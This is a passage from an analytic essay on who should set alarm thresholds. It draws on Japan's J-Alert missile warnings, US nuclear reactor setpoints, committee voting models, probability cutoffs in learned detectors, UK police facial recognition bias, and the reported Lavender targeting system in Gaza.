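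The next disputed alert came while the interim procedure was in force. North Korea launched a missile at about 7.22 a.m. on 13 April 2023. The Japanese government told people in Hokkaido to take shelter, then withdrew the alert at 8.16. Matsuno said that the missile had disappeared immediately after detection, but that the limited information available had indicated it could fall near Hokkaido (Free Malaysia Today, *Japan defends cancelled missile alert sent to millions of residents*, 2023). Japan's Ministry of Defense and Cabinet Secretariat (2023) confirmed that the missile had not landed on Japanese territory.

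The message withdrawing the alert was worded as a correction, but Matsuno insisted that the government had provided new information, not corrected anything. On Matsuno's view, an alert that was reasonable when officials sent it is not a mistake, so a lower threshold could produce many unnecessary alerts and no recorded errors. Asia News Network's *Concerns remain about Japan’s emergency warning system* criticized the government for not explaining what information the first alert was based on, but also warned against delaying alerts for fear of false ones.

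Later reforms mostly concerned how an alert ends. In April 2023 the government said that J-Alert would tell people when they no longer needed to shelter, according to The Japan News' *Japanese national alert system to inform if evacuations are cancelled* (2023). In March 2026 the Cabinet Secretariat's *北朝鮮による弾道ミサイル等の発射に係る全国瞬時警報システム（Ｊアラート）等の情報伝達及び国民保護ポータルサイト等の変更について* (2026) sorted all messages into "take shelter" and "all clear", and added messages that lift the order after a missile or debris has fallen, if necessary in only some prefectures. By reducing the time people waste on each false alert, these changes strengthen the case for a low threshold, though they do not make false alerts rarer.

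It is hard to tell whether the 2022 criterion worked. The one-minute saving is an estimate for a single past launch, and the notices give no counts of late or unnecessary alerts before and after the change. J-Alert had warned of missiles only five times by late October 2022, too few for a useful comparison.

The case shows that a political office can change an alert criterion within three months and acknowledge the drawback. It is weaker evidence that ministers chose the operating point. Civil servants issued the notices, which do not record whether a minister weighed late alerts against unnecessary ones. The notices also do not define what probability counts as "certain", so officials could change that probability without any visible change in policy. A false J-Alert mostly causes an hour of anxiety, after which everyone knows that it was false.

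### How reactors divide a threshold

American nuclear power plants divide control of their thresholds more precisely. Instruments monitor quantities such as reactor pressure, and an automatic system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when a reading reaches its setpoint. That setpoint is the innermost of four values, each with its own rules for who may change it.

The table's safety limit of 1,325 pounds per square inch comes from a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission example, and the other numbers are invented.

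| Value | Example | Meaning | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 1,325 | Beyond it, the barriers that hold in radioactive material may fail | The commission, by amending the plant's licence |
| Analytical limit | 1,200 | The point at which the safety analysis assumes that the shutdown starts | The plant's operator for minor changes, otherwise the commission |
| Limiting setpoint | 1,183 | The analytical limit minus an allowance for instrument error | The commission, or the operator using a method the commission has approved |
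| Nominal setpoint | 1,180 | The value technicians aim for when they set the instrument | Usually the operator, on the safe side of the limiting setpoint |

The legal basis for the first and third values is section 50.36, *Technical specifications*, of the nuclear regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the commission agrees. The automatic setting must be strict enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches that limit. Section 50.59 lets an operator change other parts of the plant and its safety analysis without prior approval, as long as the change leaves the technical specifications alone and passes a list of tests. One test is that the change may not increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally.

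Engineers calculate the allowance for instrument error. Regulatory Guide 1.105, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard under which engineers must be 95% confident that their allowance for each random error covers at least 95% of cases. Suppose the sensor, its drift over time and its calibration contribute independent random errors of up to 10, 8 and 4 pounds. Engineers can combine these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 13.4 pounds. If the sensor also reads 3 pounds too low, they add that in full. The total is 16.4 pounds, which they round up to 17, so the limiting setpoint is 1,183 pounds.

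Instruments drift and engineers replace them, so setpoints may need to change often. An operator can therefore ask the commission to approve a setpoint control programme, which lets it revise setpoints without amending the licence, provided it uses the approved method of calculation. Having the regulator approve the method instead of each new value is the best existing answer to the objection that senior authorities cannot take responsibility for a setting that changes frequently.

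Divided ownership has not prevented every mistake. The commission found that some plants may have operated outside their permitted values because the setpoints made too little allowance for drift. When operators set up formal programmes to deal with this, they found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineering calculations. The industry and its regulator have also disagreed about how much margin is enough. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected to a draft guide that would have allowed only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. They could argue about that number in public, which would be impossible for a secret warning threshold.

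The comparison with attack warning fails in a more basic way. A reactor operator who is unsure can set the shutdown to trigger earlier. An unnecessary shutdown loses money and puts some strain on the plant, but it usually leaves the reactor in a safer state. Attack warning has no such safe direction, because an earlier alarm raises the risk of accidental war and a later one raises the risk of an unanswered attack. Physics also largely determines how much pressure a reactor can withstand, whereas no experiment can establish how much risk of accidental war is acceptable. Finally, an enemy might study the warning instruments and try to stay just below the threshold, a problem that reactor operators do not face with pressure.

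### One decider or several

If leaders are to approve the limits, it matters whether one person's judgment is enough. Aambø compared voting rules for an imagined alliance of four members. Each member has one probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack and another of voting to retaliate when there has been none. Aambø weighted the votes in seven ways, from equal votes to a single decider, and tested each weighting on 14 sets of probabilities. Varying the number of weighted votes required for retaliation produces a ROC curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

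Equal votes had an average area under the curve of 0.932, and the single decider had the worst, at 0.719. Part of the gap comes from how Aambø measured the area. The published figures for a single decider leave out the part between the bottom left corner and the first operating point, an omission that hardly affects equal votes. Including that part raises the single decider's average to about 0.79, still much lower than the average for equal votes.

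The operating points are easier to interpret. Suppose each member would vote to retaliate after 85% of real attacks and 5% of false ones, which is one of Aambø's sets. The binomial formula then gives these results:

| Rule | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 85% | 5% |
| At least two of four | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| At least three of four | 89% | 0.05% |
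| All four | 52% | 0.0006% |

Requiring three votes is better than a single decider on both counts. Aambø prefers two votes, because that rule usually gives the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Averaged over 13 of the sets, leaving out one in which the members were close to guessing, the two-vote rule leads to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms. But maximising that difference treats a percentage point of either error as equally important, however rare attacks are. If only 1 in 1,000 alarming incidents is a real attack, this amounts to an unstated judgment that failing to retaliate is about 1,000 times as bad as retaliating by mistake.

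As with two sensors, the benefit depends on the members making errors independently, which Aambø assumes. If 1% of false incidents would deceive all four members and each member's overall error rate stays at 5%, the chance that three or more mistakenly vote to retaliate rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

A president who consults several commanders differs slightly from the model's single decider, because the commanders' advice already combines several judgments. The model also concerns votes to retaliate, so it does not show that a committee should choose the warning threshold. It does support giving whoever signs a change to the threshold a second assessment by different people, using different data where possible.

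### Four changes under divided ownership

The reactor rules are a possible model for dividing control of attack warning. The scheme below illustrates this with invented limits, and no government has said that it uses one like it. The scheme applies to the two-sensor system from the earlier example, which has a threshold of 3 on each sensor, gives about one false alarm a year and misses 0.27% of attacks.

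The president approves two limits for the warnings that reach the White House. The system may give no more than two false alarms a year, and it may miss no more than 1% of an agreed set of simulated attacks. The president also approves the rule that both sensors must agree. NORAD's commander is responsible for staying within these limits, and engineers choose the thresholds.

| Change | Who proposes it | Who signs | When it expires |
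|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration for noise | Site engineers | The chief engineer, if both limits still hold | At the next calibration |
| New satellite filter | Engineers, with an intelligence assessment | NORAD's commander if it discards only catalogued satellites, otherwise the defense secretary | After a year, or when an enemy develops a weapon it could hide |
| Looser release criteria in a crisis | NORAD's commander | The president, who sets the limits in peacetime; the commander decides when to use them | After three days, unless the defense secretary renews it |
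| Dropping the second confirmation | NORAD's commander | The president | After 24 hours, or as soon as the second sensor can confirm again |

If the noise in one sensor rises by 10% and the thresholds stay the same, false alarms increase to about 2.3 a year, which exceeds the limit on false alarms. Engineers can recalibrate by raising that sensor's threshold to 3.3, which brings false alarms back to one a year but increases misses to 0.84%. Both figures are within the limits, so the chief engineer can sign off on the change after seeing them.

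If the noise rises by 20%, the same correction requires a threshold of 3.6 and increases misses to 2.4%, which exceeds the second limit. The engineers can still avoid going to the president by leaving the noisy sensor at 3 and raising the threshold on the other sensor to 3.3, which gives about 1.6 false alarms a year and misses 0.97% of attacks. Few politicians would think of compensating for a noisy sensor by adjusting the other one, which is a good reason for them to approve limits instead of thresholds.

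For the satellite filter, the commander sees how many false tracks it removes, how many simulated attacks it hides, and which known weapons it could hide. If the filter hides none of 300 varied attacks, the rule of three shows only that it probably hides fewer than 1% of attacks like those. A filter that discards every object in a stable orbit goes to the defense secretary for a decision, because it could hide an orbital weapon. The filter has an expiry date so that someone checks it again as enemy weapons change.

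Suppose the president has agreed that the commander may lower both thresholds to 2.5 in a crisis. If the commander does so, misses fall from 0.27% to 0.05%, but false alarms rise to about 20 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm over three days is then about 15%, compared with less than 1% at the normal setting.

The president should also see how the change trades missed attacks against false alarms. If the chance of an attack during those three days is 1 in 1,000, the lower thresholds prevent about two missed attacks in a million such periods and cause about 160,000 extra false alarms. They are worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 70,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for an alarm that only sends bomber crews to their aircraft, but hardly for one that leads a president to consider launching missiles. Procedural changes, such as single-action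 release, would need the same kind of limit and expiry.

A commander might ask to drop the second confirmation to save time against a missile from a nearby submarine. The president should see the minutes saved alongside the rates of missed attacks and false alarms. With both thresholds still at 3, accepting either sensor's report would almost eliminate misses but cause nearly four false alarms a day.

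If the enemy has destroyed one type of sensor, a single sensor with a threshold of 4.6 would give one false alarm a year and miss 8.4% of attacks. That miss rate exceeds the limit, but the threshold avoids frequent false alarms. A president could approve this fallback in advance, in case nobody can reach the White House when the fallback is needed. SI 534-16 already contains release rules for when both main satellite ground stations fail, although the public version does not show who approved them.

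### Objections to the scheme

The scheme relies on a miss rate that nobody can measure directly. Engineers could satisfy the 1% limit by simulating easy attacks, so the president would need to approve both the limit and the kinds of attack simulated.

People could also avoid needing signatures from higher officials by describing a policy change as maintenance. An engineer might call a new filter a software repair, or retraining a learned detector a routine update. Limits on the whole system's error rates would catch some of these changes, but only if someone measured the rates again after each one. Remeasuring takes time, and a commander facing a new missile might reasonably prefer an untested profile of it to none.

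Expiry dates also create risks. If looser criteria lapse during a crisis, the system becomes less sensitive just when an attack is most likely. To avoid this, a defense secretary might renew them every three days without looking at the figures, which would make the safeguard a formality. An enemy that learned the timetable could also exploit it. Warning the secretary some hours before the deadline would help prevent a lapse during a crisis, but not careless renewal or exploitation by an enemy.

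Dividing the authority could itself cause confusion, because an officer who doesn't know whether a change needs the commander's signature or the president's may lose minutes finding out. NORAD also warns the Canadian government, so a limit that only the American president approved would affect how often Canadians receive false warnings and how likely they are to receive no warning of a real attack. Requiring both governments to agree would be fairer but slower, and they might want different limits.

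Leaders may also sign what they do not understand. Hayes wonders how heads of state would react if they had to read and understand the 111-page SI 534-16. A one-page summary with two error rates would be easier to follow, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out. A new president would inherit limits that a predecessor chose, perhaps under different alliances and with different weapons, and might never review them unless they expired at the start of each term.

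A regulator can keep a nuclear reactor shut down, but a warning system has to keep running even after someone finds that it has operated outside its limits. An inspector could report the breach to the president and to legislators with security clearance, but could not take the system out of service for repair. Inspectors would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the engineers, and most people with that knowledge have worked for the commands or contractors they would be inspecting.

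## Probability cutoffs in learned detectors

A learned detector is a program whose rule for telling attacks from other events comes from examples instead of a formula that engineers wrote. It usually outputs something that looks like a probability, and it raises an alarm when that output reaches a cutoff, which is a threshold on the probability scale. An engineer who retrains the detector can change how often it raises the alarm without changing the cutoff. The same cutoff of 0.9 can therefore amount to very different policies, depending on how engineers trained and adjusted the model, even though it looks like a rule that a president could understand and approve.

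### From signal to alarm

A simple classifier handles each event in four steps:

1. It reduces the sensor data to measurements, such as how bright a source is, how quickly it brightens and how it moves.
2. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The total is a raw score, *s*, which can be any number. A neural network does something similar in many layers.
3. It converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 4 becomes 0.98.
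4. It raises an alarm if that number is at or above the cutoff.

During training, software runs the model on thousands of examples that people have labelled as attacks or non-attacks, and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong outputs. Under the most common formula, the penalty on an attack example is 0.01 if the model outputs 0.99 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01, so confident mistakes change the weights the most.

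A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. For example, nine in ten of the events it rates at 0.9 should be attacks. Calibration holds only for the mix of events on which engineers trained or tested the model, and the real mix in attack warning is very different.

### What 0.9 means when attacks are rare

Engineers cannot easily train a model on data in which attacks are as rare as they are in reality. If one example in a million were an attack, a model that always output "no attack" would be 99.9999% accurate. Engineers therefore often train the model on a more even mix. Suppose the mix is half attacks and half non-attacks, and the model is perfectly calibrated on it.

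An output of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. Since the odds in the training mix were even, the factor of 9 comes entirely from the evidence and is the likelihood ratio. If only one event in a million is an attack in service, the odds become 9 to 999,999, and the true probability is about 9 in a million.

Counting events gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of attacks and 1% of harmless events produce an output of 0.9. A million events would include one attack, which would have a 9% chance of producing that output. About 10,000 of the harmless events would also produce it.

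The likelihood ratio would have to be about 9 million for the true probability to reach 90%. The model's output would then be about 0.9999999, from a raw score of 16. A screen that rounds to two decimal places would show 1.00 both for that event and for one with a likelihood ratio of 200, whose true probability is about 1 in 5,000.

Correcting the output is simple arithmetic once somebody supplies the base rate. Engineers subtract 13.8 from every raw score if they assume one attack in a million events, but only 9.2 if they assume one in 10,000. With the second assumption, the evidence needed to reach a probability of 0.9 is a hundred times weaker. Whoever enters the base rate is judging how likely war is, and that judgment affects the alarm as much as the cutoff does.

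The correction also changes how harmful each error must be, relative to the other, to justify a given cutoff. By the formula for the best threshold, a cutoff of 0.9 is justified on a corrected probability only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and on the uncorrected output only if a miss is about 111,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who approves a cutoff of 0.9 without knowing which output it applies to could be approving either policy.

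This complicates Jeffrey's proposal that experts report a probability and leave the decision to others. A president who takes an uncorrected 0.9 to mean nine chances in ten would be far too alarmed, and one who has learned to discount such figures might also discount the corrected ones.

### Updates that move the alarm

Engineers often find that a new model's outputs are too extreme, for example that events given 0.98 are attacks only 88% of the time. They commonly correct this by dividing every raw score by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 2, and the output falls from 0.98 to 0.88. If the cutoff stays at 0.9, a signal that raised an alarm before the correction no longer does, even though the signal and the model's weights are unchanged.

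Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the update leaves the detector's ROC curve the same and moves only the operating point. To keep the old operating point, engineers would have to lower the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75. An official who saw that change on a form might wrongly think they had loosened the system.

The earlier single-sensor example shows how large these effects can be. A model trained well on an even mix of examples would compute the sensor's likelihood ratio exactly, and a cutoff of 0.9 would correspond to a sensor reading of about 3.4. The table keeps the cutoff at 0.9 and changes one condition at a time.

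| Change | False alarms a year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.42% |
| Temperature of 2 | 50 | 1.2% |
| Attack examples weighted 100 times in training | 2,500 | 0.03% |
| Background readings rise by 0.5 | 1,100 | 0.42% |

Weighting multiplies the training penalty for errors on attack examples. Engineers usually do this because they have few such examples or because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Weighting adds a constant to every score, so it has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. An engineer who does this writes a judgment about the relative harm of misses and false alarms into the training software, where no commander or politician is likely to look for it.

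The last row is an example of drift, a change in the world that makes a model's training outdated. A satellite's sensor may warm with age, or a company may launch thousands of new satellites. The attack readings in this example stay the same, so misses do not change, but false alarms rise more than fivefold. A radar with an automatic threshold would measure the higher background and adjust, but a frozen model would not. Refusing all updates therefore does not keep the operating point fixed either.

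The effects of full retraining are harder to track because it can change the order of the scores as well as their size. The new model may have a better ROC curve overall but give one kind of missile a lower score than the old model did. Engineers can discover this only by running both models on the same events and comparing the scores for each missile type separately.

Learned detectors give engineers a stronger claim to run the system from day to day, since few other people could notice that a temperature setting had shifted the alarm. They also make it less plausible that engineers only carry out a policy chosen elsewhere, because the training mix and the weights contain assumptions about the likelihood of war and the harm from each error. Someone who controls only the cutoff therefore has no useful control over the threshold. The divided scheme works better here because it limits measured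 error rates rather than the cutoff.

### Attacks that exist only in training

Simulated attacks have the same weakness in training as in testing, because they contain only what their designers thought to include. If simulated infrared images have slightly smoother noise than real ones, a model may learn to treat smooth noise as a sign of attack. It would do extremely well on other images from the same simulator but might miss a real missile.

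Whoever decides how to label the training data also affects when the alarm sounds, even if the threshold stays the same. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and their early projected impact area included part of North America. Labeling such launches as attacks will make the model raise more alarms during routine tests, but labeling them as harmless may lead it to give a low score to a real attack that begins the same way.

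A model can also output a probability very close to 0 or 1 for an event unlike anything in its training data. In the sensor example, harmless readings centre on 0 and attack readings on 6. Suppose an unusual reflection produces a reading of 10. Only about one attack reading in 32,000 would be that high, so the reading fits an attack poorly. It fits ordinary noise even less well, so the model's raw score is 42 and its output is indistinguishable from 1. A likelihood ratio only compares the two explanations, so it can be extreme even when both fit poorly.

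The rising moon of 1960 was an event of this kind, and the sunlight that set off the Soviet alarm in 1983 probably was too. Engineers can add a separate test that flags readings far from all the training examples, but they must then decide what the system does with a flagged event. Holding it back rather than passing it on would reduce false alarms from strange reflections but could hide a new type of missile.

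Calibration is hardest to check at very low probabilities, where it matters most. A model that output one in a million for every event could be perfectly calibrated and would never detect an attack, so good average calibration is weak evidence that a model can detect attacks. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 million events rated one in a million, with no attacks among them, to show with 95% confidence that such events are attacks no more often than that. NORAD held 3,549 display conferences in 1983. At that rate, collecting 3 million events would take about 850 years.

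There are no real attacks to count among the events a model scores highest. Tests on simulated attacks can show that the model ranks them above harmless events, but not that 90% of the events it scores at 0.9 in service will be attacks.

### The British police threshold

British police forces have far more data, and their dispute over a learned system's threshold is unusually well documented. Police search the national database with a photograph of an unknown person, often taken from CCTV. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and returns the most similar ones that score above a threshold. A false match corresponds to a false alarm, and a miss occurs when the person in the photograph is in the database but not in the results.

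The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both missed and false matches. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches with the right person in the database and 3,914 without. The table gives the share of the first set that found the right person, then the share of the second set that returned a false match.

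| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 finds another 0.5% of the people in the database but makes false matches nearly five times as common. At 0.80, photographs of Black women returned false matches almost 100 times as often as photographs of white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the misses became uneven. The software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

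Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that police facial recognition technology was biased, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

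It is uncertain how many good leads the higher threshold eliminated. If it was 0.90 and the laboratory's results held for real searches, the software would still have found 91.9% of the people in the database. So if only 14% of searches returned anyone, at most about 15% of searches can have been for someone whose photograph was there. At the old threshold, at least 41 of every 100 searches would then have returned only the wrong people.

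But the laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. A blurred CCTV image lowers the score of a genuine match, so the higher threshold probably removed more good leads in practice than in the test. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Wilding and Boffey do not say how many of the lost matches were correct, so their account does not show whether the forces' complaint was justified.

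The national database is also more than 100 times as large as the laboratory's, so a search has more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. If each block of 180,000 images carried an independent 0.2% chance of a false match, about a fifth of searches at a threshold of 0.85 would produce a false match.

False matches become harder to study as the threshold rises. At 0.85, the laboratory could no longer tell whether the differences between groups were due to chance. It found no false matches at 0.90, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300. That estimate treats every search as independent, although the searches came from only 401 people.

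The people whom false matches could harm had little influence on the choice. As the laboratory points out, a false match affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The forces noticed every search that came back empty, but they would learn of a wrong match only if an investigation exposed it. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

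Elected politicians and regulators were slow to hear about the bias. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the department received the first findings in March 2024 and that ministers first learned of the bias that October. It is therefore unclear whether any minister knew of the council's reversal when it happened. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, complained in December 2025 in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it of the bias before the previous week, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

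The government argued in its defence that people check every result. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine each possible match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, reports that inspectors later found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces had not always recorded their searches. It adds that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is consistent with a loose threshold, though the mix of photographs may also have changed.

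The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office had published that the software, at its operational setting, finds the right person in over 99% of searches. The laboratory's figures suggest that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Publishing one error rate can therefore reveal a secret threshold to anyone who has the ROC curve. Any government that wants to publish its warning system's error rates but hide the settings faces the same risk.

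The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm, which it said police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. The new algorithm may have a better ROC curve, but it requires a new decision about the threshold. The laboratory cautions that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable, so a score of 0.80 could mean something different on the new one. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), for a law on such technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

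The dispute is most useful to nuclear warning as evidence of how quickly users can undo a threshold that was set to protect other people. It is weaker evidence of whether warning crews would press for a higher or lower threshold. Police pressed for a lower one because they want leads and can spend days checking them, but a warning crew that has to wake senior officers for every alarm may want a higher one. Police also run about 25,000 searches a month, so they could measure the effect of a change within weeks if they recorded the outcomes.

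### Reported changes of cutoff in Gaza

A more disputed case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to select people to attack in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers had trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same characteristics in other people.

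A senior officer told the magazine that the army was under constant pressure to supply more targets, and that on days without enough highly rated ones, it attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. The officer said the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

By this account, the army approved wide use of the system about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. Such a check is valid only for the cutoff used at the time. Suppose 10,000 people are above the original cutoff and 90% of them are militants. If officers lower the cutoff and add 10,000 people, only half of whom are militants, the overall share of militants falls to 70%. The original sample would not show this drop, because it included nobody from the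 second group.

The reported changes went beyond the cutoff. At times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the system then marked police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If so, changing a definition or a label also changed who received a high rating, and a rule that fixed the cutoff would not have prevented this.

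Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man, so human approval did little to make up for a lower cutoff.

The Israeli military denies the central claim. It said in a statement to the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

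Other evidence supports parts of the magazine's account. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, said that staff rank the results of a learned tool for finding militants and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that this tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology. It cited reports that military officers set the threshold, but it could not document when, where or how widely the army had used the system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

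Even if the account is accurate, choosing targets differs from warning of an attack. The officers reportedly faced demands for a certain output and chose when to strike, whereas a warning crew has no quota of alarms and must respond when a signal arrives. The case is still relevant because commanders in a war may loosen a learned system several times without repeating the test that justified its use. Blair's more authoritative account of how NORAD treated evidence in a crisis raises a similar worry about warning.

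### Human control and what people see

Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, according to AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary in a database of AI laws. Under the policy, AI should not interfere with how weapons function or how forces validate messages from their commanders, and the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human action.

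Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping the final authorization of nuclear use under human control. Encode is an advocacy group that helped to develop the section of the act containing the policy. Its statement is evidence of what the government is allowed to do, but it does not establish that a learned model already filters the infrared or radar signals that reach NORAD's officers, or what cutoff such a model would have.

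A requirement that a human order any launch does not clearly cover the choice of cutoff. Suppose a model gives a rocket body an output of 0.95, which is above the cutoff, and the president orders a launch after conferring with officers. This meets the requirement, even though they considered a launch only because the output passed the cutoff. If the model instead gives a real missile 0.85, which is below the cutoff, and discards it, no one decides whether to launch and the requirement never applies.

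It is reasonable to say that a badly chosen cutoff undermines nuclear safeguards in the broader sense, but that reading gives engineers no error rate to meet and does not identify who should approve one. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader than the statute in this respect. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Those actions surely include detecting a missile.

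Human review after the cutoff can reduce false alarms but not misses, because the officer sees only the signals that the model scored above the threshold. British police use facial recognition in the same way. Two people check each face that the software returns, and nobody checks the faces that fall below the threshold.

One response is to set a low cutoff and rely on officers to reject most of the alarms. This works only while they have time to examine the alarms properly and still take them seriously. Another response is to have people regularly examine some of the discarded signals. A random sample of one in 1,000 would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a single missed launch, so it could not replace a good detector. But it could reveal drift, and a sample taken from just below the cutoff would show officers and inspectors what kind of event the detector had begun to discard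 after its latest update.
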